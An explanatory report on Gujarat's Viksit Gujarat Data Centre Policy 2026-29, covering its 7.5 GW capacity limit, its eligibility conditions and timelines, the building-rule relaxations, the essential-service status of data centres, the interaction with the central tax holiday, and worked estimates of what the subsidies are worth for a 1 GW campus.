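# Gujarat's Data Centre Policy 2026-29 and its 7.5 GW target

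## What Gujarat announced, and the background

The Viksit Gujarat Data Centre Policy 2026-29 is a subsidy scheme meant to attract very large data centres, especially for artificial intelligence, to Gujarat, a state on India's west coast. "Viksit" means "developed", and the name echoes Viksit Bharat 2047, the national government's vision of a developed India by 2047. Chief Minister Bhupendra Patel launched the policy on 9 July 2026 in Gandhinagar, the state capital, according to IANS's *Gujarat will become country's best destination for data centres, says CM Patel* (2026). The state's Department of Science and Technology drafted it, according to W.Media's *Gujarat data center policy expected to attract investments worth US$ 62.9 billion* (2026).

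The launch focused on a target of 7.5 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity, which is also the most the state will subsidise, and on the investment expected to follow. The state's chief secretary, its most senior civil servant, expects Rs 6 lakh crore. A crore is ten million and a lakh crore is a trillion, so this is Rs 6 trillion, or about US$63 billion.

The Rs 6 lakh crore investment figure appears to be the 7.5 GW capacity figure multiplied by a going rate for construction. It works out to Rs 80 crore per megawatt (MW), close to the usual cost of Rs 70 to 75 crore that the newspaper Gujarat Samachar gave in *Gujarat struggles to attract data centres as other states surge ahead* (2025). The state can therefore expect to reach the investment figure only if developers build most of the 7.5 GW.

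On 7 August the government notified the policy by Government Resolution, IANS reported, and invited companies to a web portal with the eligibility rules and the first application steps. A Government Resolution is an order that a department issues on the government's own authority, without a bill or a vote in the legislature. The same department, Gujarat's Department of Science and Technology, used this form in 2022 to issue *Implementation Guidelines for Gujarat IT / ITeS Policy (2022 – 27)*, which brought a set of subsidy rules into force that day. By contrast, the national tax amendment of August 2026, which also concerns data centres, needed a bill, a vote in Parliament on 10 August and the President's assent on 17 August, as Outlook Business reported in *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President's assent*.

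In February 2026, a few months before the policy, the department issued a notification under a state Act of 1972 declaring the operation of data centres an "essential service", according to DeshGujarat's *Gujarat Govt notifies Data Centres as ‘Essential Service’* (2026). Unlike this declaration, the subsidies are not backed by a statute of their own.

The department can issue or change such a policy quickly. It amended its previous technology policy in October 2024, about halfway through that policy's term. The lawyers Dasgupta, Basu and Ambasht write in *Gujarat’s Bets on Data Center Opportunity* that the new policy runs for three years from notification unless another policy supersedes it or the High-Powered Committee, the state body that considers projects, extends it. Some of the subsidies run for 20 years, so an investor who counts on them is relying on several future governments to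 honour an administrative order, and on whatever commitments its own project's approval contains.

Sources differ slightly on when the policy's three years began. India Briefing's *Gujarat Data Center Policy 2026-29* dates the policy from its launch on 9 July, while the lawyers count from its notification on 7 August. The difference matters only to a company still waiting in July 2029 for in-principle approval, the state's provisional acceptance of a project. Companies have to win that approval within the three years, but a campus approved near the end would open later.

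### Data centres, power and energy

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses racks of computers, called servers, for storing and processing data on a large scale. Servers need a steady electricity supply, backup power, fast network links and cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat. Electricity and cooling limit how much computing a site can hold, so the industry measures data centres in megawatts rather than floor area.

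Artificial intelligence has increased the power each rack uses. Gujarat's earlier subsidy rules required at least 150 racks or 900 kilowatts (kW) of computing, which works out at 6 kW a rack. AI systems use graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which consume far more electricity and give off much more heat than conventional processors, according to Outlook India's *Why Gujarat wants to become India's AI capital*. Training a model can keep them running continuously for weeks or months. Racks like these are hard to cool with fans. Operators are turning to systems that bring liquid directly to the chips or immerse the hardware in it, according to the property consultancy Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update 2025*.

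"Hyperscale" describes data centres of the size that the largest cloud and AI companies need. The word has no fixed threshold, but Gujarat's policy sets one at an IT load of at least 150 MW. IT load is the electrical power that the computers can draw. A site also uses power for cooling and lighting, and loses some in its electrical equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), which measures this overhead, is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.3, a site draws 13 kW for every 10 kW that reaches the computers.

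A gigawatt is a measure of power, the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment. Energy, which appears on the electricity bill, is that rate multiplied by time. Indians usually count it in "units" of one kilowatt-hour. The two are easy to mix up. Gujarat Samachar, for example, reported that a 2 MW data centre needs 2 megawatts "per second", but a megawatt is already a rate.

Suppose a campus has 1 GW of IT load and a PUE of 1.3. Its computers will rarely all run at full power, so assume they draw 80 per cent of their maximum on average. A year has 8,760 hours.

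1 GW × 0.8 × 1.3 × 8,760 hours = about 9,110 gigawatt-hours

A gigawatt-hour is a million units, so the campus consumes about 9.1 billion units a year. It draws 1.04 GW on average, slightly more than its nominal size, because cooling and other overheads add more demand than idle computers remove. Each 0.1 increase in the PUE adds about 0.7 billion units a year, as does raising average use from 80 to 86 per cent.

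### How much India has now

Gujarat's science and technology minister, Arjun Modhwadia, has given two figures for India's current data centre capacity. In July he put it at 2 to 3 GW, W.Media reported. On 11 September he told the state Assembly it was 1.5 GW, which made Gujarat's 7.5 GW target five times as large, according to Prokerala's *In Gujarat Assembly, Minister says state aims to become AI-era prime mover* (2026).

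The September figure is much more accurate. In a count published in 2026, Knight Frank found 1.6 GW of live capacity in India's seven main markets at the end of 2025, with another 322 MW under construction. Even if all of that had opened by July, the total would have been just over 1.9 GW, below the minister's lower bound. Knight Frank counts only built capacity that is available to lease in those markets, so companies' private server rooms and sites in smaller cities would add some capacity. But the central government's own publicity in February quoted an industry estimate of only 1,280 MW for cloud data centres.

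| Market | Live IT capacity, 2016 (MW) | Live IT capacity, 2025 (MW) | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | 96.8 | 766.6 | 47% |
| Chennai | 27.4 | 191.5 | 12% |
| Delhi region | 22.3 | 174.5 | 11% |
| Bengaluru | 77.6 | 169.5 | 10% |
| Hyderabad | 37.1 | 151.4 | 9% |
| Pune | 31.4 | 145.3 | 9% |
| Kolkata | 3.9 | 23.1 | 1% |

Nearly half of the capacity is in Mumbai, which has the banks, a dense fibre network and many of the undersea cables. KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) puts about 90 per cent in Mumbai, Chennai, Bengaluru and the Delhi region. Knight Frank puts the share of those four at 80 per cent, with most of the rest in Hyderabad and Pune, and lists no city in Gujarat.

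One campus of the policy's minimum size would match all the data centre capacity now live in Hyderabad. The seven markets added 371.5 MW in 2025, and at that pace 7.5 GW would take about 20 years. But demand is shifting quickly towards AI, which accounted for 78 per cent of the data centre capacity that customers leased in India in 2025, up from 23 per cent the year before.

Modhwadia justified the policy by telling the Assembly that India generates around 20 per cent of global data but holds around 2 per cent of the world's data centre capacity. His own totals, 1.5 GW in India out of 122 GW worldwide, put India's share of capacity closer to 1.2 per cent. The same figures give the United States 53 GW and the United Kingdom 2.5 GW, a third of the 7.5 GW that Gujarat alone is prepared to subsidise.

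### From small subsidies to large ones

In March 2025, Gujarat Samachar reported that the state had no commercial data centres, only small ones that some companies and GIFT City, the state's financial district, had for their own use. The state also had no landing station for undersea cables. Uttar Pradesh, Karnataka, Tamil Nadu and Maharashtra had by then introduced special policies to attract the industry, so it is hard to accept the launch publicity's description of Gujarat's policy as the first of its kind in India, unless the phrase refers to its focus on green hyperscale sites. It is Gujarat's first policy devoted to data centres.

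The newspaper went too far in one respect when it wrote that Gujarat had no provisions for data centres. The state's IT/ITeS Policy 2022-27, launched in February 2022 for information technology and the services that depend on it, covered them. In its 2025 invitation to investors, Gujarat's Directorate of ICT & e-Governance, in *Expression of Interest (EOI) for Inviting Companies for Setting-up Data Center* (2025), listed what was on offer:

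- up to 30 per cent of eligible capital spending, with a ceiling of Rs 50 crore or Rs 200 crore depending on the category of the project
- 15 per cent of eligible operating spending, up to Rs 40 crore
- help with loan interest, at up to 7 per cent of the principal
- a full refund of electricity duty, the state's tax on electricity consumption
- hiring grants of up to Rs 60,000, and refunds of employers' contributions to staff provident funds

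To qualify, a data centre needed 4,000 square feet of floor space and one of the following: 150 racks, 900 kW of computing or 200,000 processor cores. It also had to reach "tier three", an industry grade for sites that can keep running during maintenance. The 2022 guidelines limited the separate power tariff subsidy for data centres to five years.

The Rs 200 crore ceiling made the 30 per cent support small for large projects. At Rs 70 to 75 crore per megawatt, a developer would reach the ceiling after about 9 MW. On a 150 MW campus costing some Rs 11,000 crore, Rs 200 crore would cover less than 2 per cent of the cost.

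The Directorate's call ran from 2 July to 11 August 2025. It asked for expressions of interest, which are non-binding statements that a company wants to build. Applicants had to be at least five years old, have their core business in information technology, and submit a timetable and a plan for using green power. The call did not commit the state either, since it was "not an offer" and the state reserved the right to withdraw.

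Companies were already planning larger data centres in Gujarat. Reliance, the Indian conglomerate, announced a 1 GW campus at Jamnagar in 2025. On 19 February 2026 the state signed a memorandum with L&T Vyoma, part of the engineering group Larsen & Toubro, to explore a 250 MW campus at Dholera, a planned industrial city that the new policy favours. DeshGujarat's *Gujarat govt inks MoU with L&T Vyoma for Hyperscale AI Data Centre* (2026) gives the estimated investment as Rs 25,000 crore. A capital grant of Rs 200 crore would be less than 1 per cent of that. Five months later the new policy replaced the old data centre incentives and raised the minimum size from 900 kW to 150 MW, more than 160 times the old threshold.

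### The central government's tax holiday

The other spur came from the central government. At the launch, Patel pointed to a "20-year tax holiday" in its annual Union Budget. PIB's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), an explainer from the central government's press office, sets out the terms. A foreign company that sells cloud services around the world from data centres in India will pay no Indian tax on the income from those global operations. The exemption covers the 21 tax years from 2026-27 to 2046-47 and ends on 31 March 2047.

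Indian law can treat a foreign company's income as arising in India if the company has assets or a "business connection" there, so a cloud provider serving customers in Europe from servers in Gujarat might face an Indian tax claim on part of its European sales. The exemption removes that risk for the foreign company, but the Indian company that runs the data centre still pays tax on its profits.

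As first enacted, the exemption had several conditions. The central government had to name the foreign company in an official notification, and its electronics ministry had to do the same for the data centre. An Indian company had to own and operate the site, and the foreign company could not own or operate any of its physical infrastructure. Sales to customers in India had to pass through an Indian reseller, which keeps the profit on those sales taxable in India. If the data centre operator belongs to the same group as its foreign customer, the tax authorities accept a profit margin of 15 per cent on the operator's costs without detailed scrutiny.

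Parliament loosened these terms in August 2026, in the same fortnight that Gujarat notified its policy. The amendment dropped both notification requirements and let the Indian operator lease its data centre instead of owning it, as Joseph (2026) summarises in *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*. The rules on resellers and on the foreign company's role did not change. The tax authority says it ended the notifications to make doing business easier, in an explanation TaxGuru reproduces in *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*. Rao notes in *India’s Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2026* that the government will prescribe further conditions separately.

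Gujarat subsidises the company that builds a data centre, while the central government's tax holiday goes to the foreign company that uses it. A developer in Gujarat can therefore collect the subsidies and use the tax holiday to attract tenants. The holiday covers the use of data centres anywhere in India, so it gives Gujarat no advantage over Mumbai or Chennai. Because it has a fixed end date, a campus that opens in April 2030 can offer foreign tenants 17 tax-free years instead of 21.

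## Who qualifies, and what the 7.5 GW figure means

Gujarat's own subsidies go only to very large projects that the state has approved. Most of the public detail on the conditions comes from two summaries for investors, a fuller one by Dasgupta and colleagues at the law firm DSK Legal and another published by India Briefing. Neither has the legal force of the Government Resolution, so a developer would have to check any disputed point against the resolution.

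### The conditions

To qualify, a project needs an approved IT load of at least 150 MW. The applicant can be a company, a special purpose vehicle (a company that exists to hold one project) or another legal entity, and can either develop or operate the data centre. Modhwadia told the Assembly that data centres generally range from 50 or 100 MW up to 2 GW, Prokerala reported. The minimum therefore excludes the smaller projects in that range, and Policy Mandala, a policy newsletter, calls the support "highly selective".

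The 150 MW refers to approved capacity, and large campuses open in stages. L&T Vyoma plans to build its 250 MW campus at Dholera in phases, according to DeshGujarat. Neither summary covers what happens if a company wins approval for 150 MW, builds 60 MW and stops. The company would collect less money, because most of the subsidies depend on how much it spends or how much electricity it uses. It is unclear whether it would also have to return money it had already received.

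According to India Briefing, a project that already receives incentives under another Gujarat scheme cannot also claim those in the data centre policy, though it can combine the policy's incentives with central government ones. This restriction applies to projects, so a conglomerate with a subsidised factory in Gujarat could presumably still apply with a new data centre. The project must also meet the 51 per cent rule on green electricity.

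Several companies often share the cost of a hyperscale campus. One may build it, another may run it, and a tenant may install the servers. Dasgupta and colleagues write that the state will consider the spending of joint ventures, subsidiaries, affiliates, developers, operators and users together. This should help projects with foreign tenants. A foreign cloud company that wants the tax holiday cannot own the site's physical infrastructure, so an Indian company has to buy the equipment. Joint counting includes that purchase in the project's eligible investment.

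The joint counting applies to money, and Dasgupta and colleagues do not extend it to megawatts, so two affiliates with neighbouring 75 MW buildings cannot assume that the state will treat them as one 150 MW project.

The summaries differ on when a project must get its in-principle approval. India Briefing says it must come within the policy period, between 2026 and 2029. Dasgupta and colleagues write that it must have come "3 years before the current policy", which looks like a slip for "within three years of". India Briefing is almost certainly right. Dasgupta and colleagues themselves count several subsidy periods from approval "under this Policy", which no project could have had before the policy existed. Taken literally, their sentence would also restrict the scheme to projects approved before the policy began, and the state would have no reason to invite new applications.

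### From first filing to last claim

A company starts by submitting a Pre-Expression of Interest on the policy's web portal, according to IANS (2026). The 2025 call for data centres under the old technology policy gives an idea of what the department wants to know at this stage. Gujarat's Directorate of ICT & e-Governance asked for a detailed proposal, statements of financial and technical capability, and the names of any partners. Its forms covered three years of turnover, the capacity of the applicant's existing data centres, their cooling systems and the risks encountered in earlier projects. If any terms were ambiguous, applicants had to accept the interpretation most favourable to the state.

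That call allowed each company only one proposal. The new process seems to allow more, since by September 2026 the state had expressions of interest from 17 parties for 19 projects.

The company then has to apply for in-principle approval, and the High-Powered Committee and the state government consider its proposed investment. In a Gujarati newspaper report on the launch, Sagathiya (2026) described a "single window" for approvals, where a company deals with one office instead of many.

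A company's spending counts towards its subsidies for eight years after it receives in-principle approval, with a possible extension of up to two years. Earlier spending does not count, so developers have a reason to delay large equipment orders until they have the approval.

The company can claim the subsidies on its running costs, including electricity, for 20 years from the date the data centre begins commercial operations. The table gives the dates for a project approved in August 2029, just before the window closes.

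| What runs | Counted from | Length | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window for in-principle approval | Notification in August 2026 | 3 years, unless the state extends or replaces the policy | August 2029 |
| Spending that counts as eligible investment | In-principle approval | 8 years, plus up to 2 | August 2037, or 2039 with the extension |
| SGST refunds on machinery and buildings | In-principle approval | 8 years | August 2037 |
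| Claims for the Dholera capital subsidy | In-principle approval | 10 years | August 2039 |
| Electricity subsidies, and SGST refunds on operating services | Start of commercial operations | 20 years | 2059, if the campus opens in 2039 |

Dasgupta and colleagues mention the two-year extension for the investment period but not for the SGST refunds. Machinery that a company buys in the ninth year may therefore count as eligible investment without earning the tax refund.

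It is also unclear whether each phase of a campus gets its own 20 years of electricity subsidies. If the 20 years start for the whole campus when the first building opens, a building that opens eight years later will receive subsidies for only 12 years. That would favour developers who build quickly. If each phase gets its own 20 years, a company could build slowly without losing any subsidy years.

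### The 7.5 GW limit and the 2029 date

News reports differ on whether the 7.5 GW target has a deadline. IANS put "by 2029" in the headline of its report on the notification, but the story gives no completion date. Policy Mandala wrote that the state aims to create the capacity by 2029. The Hindu's *Gujarat launches first Data Centre Policy* (2026) gave the timeframe as "over the policy period", which also means by 2029. ANI's report on the notification, *Gujarat Targets 7.5 GW Green AI Data Centre Capacity* (2026), gave no date for the target.

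In both investor summaries, 7.5 GW is the capacity eligible for incentives, and the three years are the period for approving projects. Developers have eight years to invest, so one whose project is approved in mid-2029 could still be investing in 2037, or in 2039 with the extension. This long investment period suggests that the government did not expect all 7.5 GW to be running by 2029. Neither summary gives a date by which a campus must open.

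To complete the 7.5 GW by August 2029, developers would also have to open 2.5 GW a year, nearly seven times what India's seven main markets together added in 2025. L&T Vyoma's campus at Dholera would supply only a thirtieth of the 7.5 GW, and DeshGujarat reports that its development is proposed to begin in 2028.

Suppose instead that the state approves the full 7.5 GW at the end of 2026 and developers build it at an even pace over eight years. About 2.4 GW would be ready by August 2029, and the last of it at the end of 2034. Projects usually start slowly, so the 2029 figure would probably be lower. Developers are free to build faster, and they have a reason to because the tax holiday ends on a fixed date.

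The 7.5 GW limit may rise, and is better understood as the size of a first round than as a permanent ceiling. At the launch, IANS described 7.5 GW as an "initial capacity" in *Gujarat Data Centre Policy 2026-29* (2026). Sagathiya reported that the state was planning for up to 8 GW, and attached the Rs 6 lakh crore of investment to a "first phase". In September Modhwadia told the Assembly that the government initially intended to approve 7.5 GW in a single phase, and would then decide on more according to requirements and available capacity.

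It is less clear how the state will measure the 7.5 GW. Dasgupta and colleagues write that incentives are available "up to an aggregate installed capacity target of 7.5 GW in the State", and India Briefing also refers to installed capacity. Read literally, this means the state would count what developers have built, so faster rivals might use up the limit before an approved company finishes building. The minister's plan implies that the state will approve no more than 7.5 GW in total, which would prevent this unless the state also counts data centres that take no subsidy under the policy. In that case, a large campus built outside the scheme would reduce the capacity the state could subsidise.

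The 150 MW minimum refers to IT load, and the 7.5 GW limit presumably does too. If "installed capacity" also includes cooling and other overheads, the limit would allow only about 5.8 GW of IT load at a PUE of 1.3.

### Choosing among the applicants

Counted as IT load, the 7.5 GW limit allows at most 50 projects of the minimum size, or seven of 1 GW. Companies had proposed 27 projects with about 24 GW of capacity by early November, according to Akila News (2026), so the state can approve less than a third of that capacity. The proposed projects average nearly 900 MW, and only eight of that size would fit within the limit.

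Neither summary gives criteria for choosing among the proposals. The minister's plan to approve the capacity in a single phase suggests that the committee will compare many proposals at once, rather than take applications in the order they arrive. That would let it favour companies that already have land, finance and customers. The committee cannot choose by location alone, because the proposals for Dholera total more than twice the limit.

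A single phase would also make the three-year window matter less. If the state allots all 7.5 GW in the first round, a company that applies in 2028 will have a chance only if the state opens a second round or an approved project drops out.

The committee will also have to weigh a few giant campuses against a larger number of smaller ones. Fewer sites would need fewer power and water connections, but the target would depend more on each developer. Losing a 1 GW project would remove 13 per cent of the planned capacity, compared with 2 per cent for a 150 MW project.

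Approvals that lead to no construction are a bigger risk. An approved company has eight years to invest and may lose little by waiting to see how demand develops. Meanwhile, if the state counts approvals against the limit, no other company can use that share. If a third of the approved capacity never gets built and the state does not reallocate it, Gujarat will end up with 5 GW.

The state could guard against this by requiring deposits or setting construction deadlines. The summaries mention neither, although individual approvals may contain such terms. Policy Mandala notes that the policy provides for an annual review but does not define its indicators. The newsletter suggests tracking measures such as actual investment and operating capacity, and making continued incentives depend on verified performance. The state could also use these figures to identify stalled projects and offer their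 capacity to other applicants.

### Building rules and clearances

The policy also relaxes several building rules. A data centre holds a great deal of heavy equipment and few people, so rules that make sense for an office block can force its developer to leave land empty or provide parking that nobody uses. Dasgupta and colleagues list these terms:

- Buildings may cover up to 70 per cent of the plot.
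- Developers may use additional floor space index (FSI), the ratio of total floor area to plot area, as far as local regulations permit.
- A site needs one car space for every 1,000 square metres of office area.
- Diesel generators, transformers and other utilities may stand on any floor or on the roof, if the fire department has no objection.
- Chillers may go on the roof, subject to structural safety and clearance from the Airports Authority of India.
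- Boundary walls may be up to 3.6 metres high.

The coverage rule allows buildings to occupy 7 hectares of a 10-hectare plot. A campus with 5,000 square metres of offices needs five parking spaces, however large its server halls are. India Briefing adds that floor heights are flexible, which helps developers fit cooling pipes and cables. The value of the extra FSI is harder to judge because neither summary gives a figure and local regulations differ.

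Developers may sublet land or floor space within the site, which matters because many data centre companies earn their money by renting out space. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, the permission carries no additional cost "at first instance", which suggests that a later round of subletting could attract a charge.

The state also offers help with permits through what Indian Infrastructure's *Gujarat government launches Data Centre Policy 2026-29* calls a dedicated investor facilitation mechanism. This should help most where the state's own departments make the decision. The state can support an application but cannot guarantee the result when another body decides, such as the Airports Authority of India, which answers to the central government, or the Gujarat Electricity Regulatory Commission, which rules on applications for electricity distribution licences.

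Dasgupta and colleagues are similarly cautious about dual power feeders, writing that the state will "facilitate" them. The promise on water is firmer, with an uninterrupted supply up to the data centre's doorstep.

### Essential-service status

The policy keeps the essential-service status that the department gave data centres in February 2026. According to DeshGujarat, the department argued in its notification that a disruption to data centres would cause "grave hardship to the public" because they support government services, financial systems, healthcare platforms and communication networks. Hospitals, sanitation, water supply, electricity and transport are also essential services in Gujarat.

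For workers, the February notification matters mainly because it could limit strikes. Indian laws of this type generally let a government ban strikes in an essential service by a separate order, usually for a limited period, and penalise people who defy it. If Gujarat's 1972 Act follows that pattern, the notification allowed the state to ban a strike at a data centre when a dispute arises, but did not itself outlaw strikes. DeshGujarat describes the power only in general terms, as one to ensure continuity and take "necessary action in case of disruption". The power gives operators some protection against stoppages but weakens their employees' bargaining position, since the government is most likely to step in when a strike would have the greatest effect.

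The declaration applies to data centres of any size, including those too small for the new subsidies. It covers operation, management, maintenance and support, but not construction. The department's reasoning fits a site that handles hospital records or bank payments much better than a campus that trains AI models for foreign customers. Staff at both come under the same law, although a week's stoppage at the AI campus could cost its owner a lot of money while causing the public in Gujarat little hardship.

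## What the subsidies are worth

A developer that builds a 1 GW campus at Dholera could collect about Rs 40,000 crore (US$4.2 billion) in subsidies from Gujarat over 20 years, equal to half the likely cost of construction. Nearly nine-tenths of the money would go towards running costs, mainly electricity, and the rest towards construction. The total depends on assumptions about tax rates, electricity prices and where the developer buys its equipment.

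The terms below come from Dasgupta and colleagues, except for the condition on input tax credit, which Akila News reported.

| Subsidy | Rate | Period | Main limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital subsidy | 2.5% of eligible investment | Claims for 10 years from in-principle approval | Dholera only |
| Interest subsidy | Up to 4% a year on term loans | 10 years | Rs 25 crore a year |
| Power tariff subsidy | Re 1 per unit | 20 years from start of operations | No separate limit |
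| Electricity duty | Full refund | 20 years from start of operations | Duty actually paid |
| Stamp duty and registration fees | Full exemption | On purchase or lease | Land only |
| SGST on machinery and buildings | Full refund | 8 years from in-principle approval | Company gives up its input tax credit |
| SGST on operating services | Full refund of net SGST | 20 years from start of operations | Services consumed in Gujarat |

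The policy also subsidises desalination plants. All the aid together cannot exceed 75 per cent of a project's eligible investment.

### Eligible investment

According to India Briefing, eligible investment covers buildings, electrical and mechanical systems, cooling, networking, backup power, security systems and other essential infrastructure. Land, land development and semiconductor chips do not count.

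Eligible investment is also capped at 80 per cent of a project's total fixed investment or Rs 60,000 crore, whichever is lower, according to Dasgupta and colleagues. The state's targets imply a cost of Rs 80 crore per megawatt, or Rs 80,000 crore for a 1 GW campus. Eighty per cent of that is Rs 64,000 crore, so the campus's eligible investment would be capped at Rs 60,000 crore.

This limit probably restricts all the subsidies together. The lawyers mention it in their paragraph on the capital subsidy, but they word it as a limit on the eligible investment "considered under this Policy", and the 75 per cent ceiling on total aid is a share of the same investment. If the limit restricted only the capital subsidy, the ceiling on aid for a 1 GW campus would rise from Rs 45,000 crore to nearly Rs 60,000 crore.

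The capital subsidy excludes chips, which are usually the largest cost of an AI data centre. Processors and memory can cost more than the buildings, power equipment and cooling combined. If they cost twice as much, a campus with Rs 80,000 crore of other spending would cost Rs 2.4 lakh crore in all, and two-thirds of that would not qualify for the subsidy.

The investment figures for Gujarat's projects seem to leave out most of this chip spending. L&T Vyoma's plan for Dholera, as DeshGujarat reported it, works out at Rs 1 lakh crore per gigawatt, and the 27 proposals that Akila News counted average about Rs 96,000 crore per gigawatt. Neither figure is far enough above ordinary construction costs to leave much room for a full set of AI processors.

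The exclusion may be awkward to apply. Developers buy processors already mounted in servers with memory, power supplies and cooling plates, often at a single price for the whole server. If the other parts are eligible, someone will have to work out how much of each invoice is for the processors.

The subsidy can also depend on whether chips count towards total fixed investment, because the state limits eligible investment to 80 per cent of that total. For a 150 MW campus with Rs 12,000 crore of spending other than chips, eligible investment is at most Rs 9,600 crore if the total excludes chips, but nearly all of the Rs 12,000 crore could qualify if it includes them. A 1 GW campus would gain nothing from including chips because it has already reached the Rs 60,000 crore cap.

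### Help with construction

According to Dasgupta and colleagues, the capital subsidy is 2.5 per cent of the investment in total, and a company has ten years to submit its claims. Sagathiya described it as 2.5 per cent for up to ten years, which a reader could take to mean 2.5 per cent every year, or a quarter of the investment. At 2.5 per cent in total, the subsidy for the 1 GW campus comes to Rs 1,500 crore. Battery storage can account for no more than a tenth of the subsidy, so spending on batteries beyond Rs 6,000 crore would earn nothing extra.

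A subsidy of Rs 1,500 crore is a weak reason to choose Dholera over another site in Gujarat. Spread over 20 years of electricity use, it equals about 8 paise (Rs 0.08) per unit. A developer that could buy power 8 paise cheaper elsewhere in the state would save about as much as the subsidy is worth.

Sources disagree on whether the interest subsidy is also for Dholera alone. Vision IAS, which coaches candidates for India's civil service exams, lists it under Dholera in *Explained* (2026), its digest of a newspaper article. Dasgupta and colleagues, India Briefing and Indian Infrastructure attach the Dholera condition only to the capital subsidy. The minister told the Assembly that Dholera investors would get an "additional" 2.5 per cent capital subsidy, and Prokerala's report of the statement does not mention interest. The interest subsidy therefore probably applies across the state.

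The interest subsidy makes little difference to large projects because it is capped at Rs 25 crore a year. At a subsidy rate of 4 per cent, a loan of Rs 625 crore is enough to reach the cap. If a developer borrowed 70 per cent of the cost of an Rs 80,000 crore project, or Rs 56,000 crore, the subsidy would cut its interest rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. On a 150 MW campus with the same share of debt, the cut would be about 0.3 points. The subsidy covers only term loans taken from banks and financial institutions for fixed investment, so a company that raises money by selling bonds would presumably get nothing.

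The exemption from stamp duty, a tax on documents such as land deeds, is worth even less. If the land for a campus cost Rs 500 crore, and duty and registration fees came to 6 per cent, the developer would save Rs 30 crore.

Some factories can get far more help with construction under Gujarat's general industrial policy of 2026. The policy lets companies choose their own mix of capital, interest and power subsidies, according to EY's *Decoding Viksit Gujarat Industrial Policy 2026* (2026). One option listed by JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, is a grant of 30 per cent of fixed investment, 12 times the rate for data centres at Dholera, paid in instalments over 5 to 12 years.

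### Help with electricity

The power subsidy of Re 1 per unit is the largest item. The 1 GW campus consumes about 9.1 billion units a year, so it would receive Rs 911 crore a year, or about Rs 18,200 crore over 20 years.

Vision IAS says the subsidy applies to power "consumed", and none of the summaries restricts it to electricity from the local distribution company. It should therefore cover power that a data centre buys from a solar or wind farm through open access, as many developers will need to do to meet the 51 per cent rule. It is less clear whether a company can claim the subsidy on electricity from its own plant.

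Because the subsidy depends on consumption, a site that wastes power receives more. Raising the PUE from 1.3 to 1.4 would add 0.7 billion units and Rs 70 crore of subsidy a year. The company would still pay the rest of the price of those units, so it would lose money by wasting them, but less than it would without the subsidy.

The summaries mention no inflation adjustment for the subsidy. After 20 years of 4 per cent inflation, a rupee would buy what 46 paise buys today, so the subsidy will cover a shrinking share of the electricity bill if power prices keep up with inflation.

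If electricity duty is a percentage of the price, the refund grows with the bill. None of the summaries gives the rate for a hyperscale data centre. If it were 15 per cent on a price of Rs 6 per unit, or 90 paise per unit, the refund would be worth Rs 820 crore a year, nearly as much as the power subsidy. At 10 per cent, it would be worth Rs 547 crore.

On these assumptions, a data centre pays Rs 6.90 per unit including duty and later gets back Rs 1.90, which lowers its electricity cost by 28 per cent. For the 1 GW campus, the yearly bill falls from about Rs 6,290 crore to Rs 4,560 crore. The company needs enough cash to pay the duty before it can claim it back.

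The general industrial policy also has a power subsidy. JETRO lists it at Re 1 or Rs 2 per unit, depending on how developed the area is, for up to 12 years and capped at 20 per cent of fixed investment. At Re 1 per unit for 12 years, the 1 GW campus would receive about Rs 10,900 crore. The data centre policy's eight extra years would add Rs 7,300 crore.

### Refunds of SGST

When a company buys from a supplier in the same state, India's goods and services tax (GST) is split equally between the central government and the state, whose half is called SGST. Purchases from other states and imports carry a single integrated tax instead. A refund of SGST therefore helps with machinery bought in Gujarat, but not with chillers from a factory in Maharashtra or servers shipped directly from Taiwan, unless the state's detailed rules also cover the integrated tax. Developers will have a reason to order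 through suppliers registered in Gujarat.

Akila News reports that the state will refund SGST on machinery and buildings only if the company permanently reverses its input tax credit. This credit lets a business subtract the GST it has paid on purchases from the GST it owes on sales. If GST is 18 per cent, a developer that buys Rs 100 crore of transformers in Gujarat pays Rs 9 crore in SGST. Without the condition, it could subtract that Rs 9 crore from the tax on its sales and also get a Rs 9 crore refund from the state.

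A company with plenty of taxable sales may prefer the credit because it can use it as soon as it owes tax, while the refund is subject to the policy's annual limit and may arrive years later. The refund is worth more to a company that cannot use the credit, such as one that mostly sells exports, which carry no GST.

Gujarat's refund also helps where Indian tax law denies the credit altogether, as it generally does for constructing buildings. But a draft national data centre policy proposed that the electronics ministry ask the finance ministry to allow the credit on construction, cooling and electrical systems, as Aryan reported in the newspaper Business Standard in September 2025. If the finance ministry agrees, fewer developers will need the refund.

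The 20-year refund on operating services covers only "net" SGST. Under its earlier textile and industrial policies, the state paid companies the net SGST shown in their regular tax returns, which is the amount they still owed after using their credits, according to minutes published by the GST Council (2024), the body that sets the tax. If the data centre policy works the same way, the refund will cover tax on what a data centre sells to customers in Gujarat. Customers in other states pay the integrated tax, so a campus that serves the whole country would get little.

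The lawyers' wording could also refer to services that the data centre buys, such as maintenance and security, and those amounts would also be modest. Vision IAS mentions "full reimbursement for eligible expenses on infrastructure and services", which makes the benefit sound much larger than it is, because the state refunds only the SGST on those expenses.

The value of the subsidies depends heavily on whether the state refunds SGST on chips. Chips are excluded from eligible investment, but neither investor summary makes clear whether that also rules out the refund. If a developer bought Rs 1.6 lakh crore of chips through a distributor in Gujarat, SGST at 9 per cent would come to Rs 14,400 crore, nearly as much as the entire refund of electricity duty.

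### The total for a 1 GW campus

The estimate below assumes that the developer buys half of its eligible investment in Gujarat, gives up the credit on all of it, and gets no refund on chips. It also assumes Rs 500 crore a year of operating services that qualify for the SGST refund.

| Subsidy | Calculation | Total (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital subsidy | 2.5% of Rs 60,000 crore | 1,500 |
| Interest subsidy | Rs 25 crore a year for 10 years | 250 |
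| Stamp duty and registration | 6% of Rs 500 crore | 30 |
| SGST on machinery and buildings | 9% of Rs 30,000 crore | 2,700 |
| Power tariff subsidy | Re 1 on 9.1 billion units a year for 20 years | 18,200 |
| Electricity duty | 90 paise on the same units | 16,400 |
| SGST on operating services | 9% of Rs 500 crore a year for 20 years | 900 |
| **Total** | | **about 40,000** |

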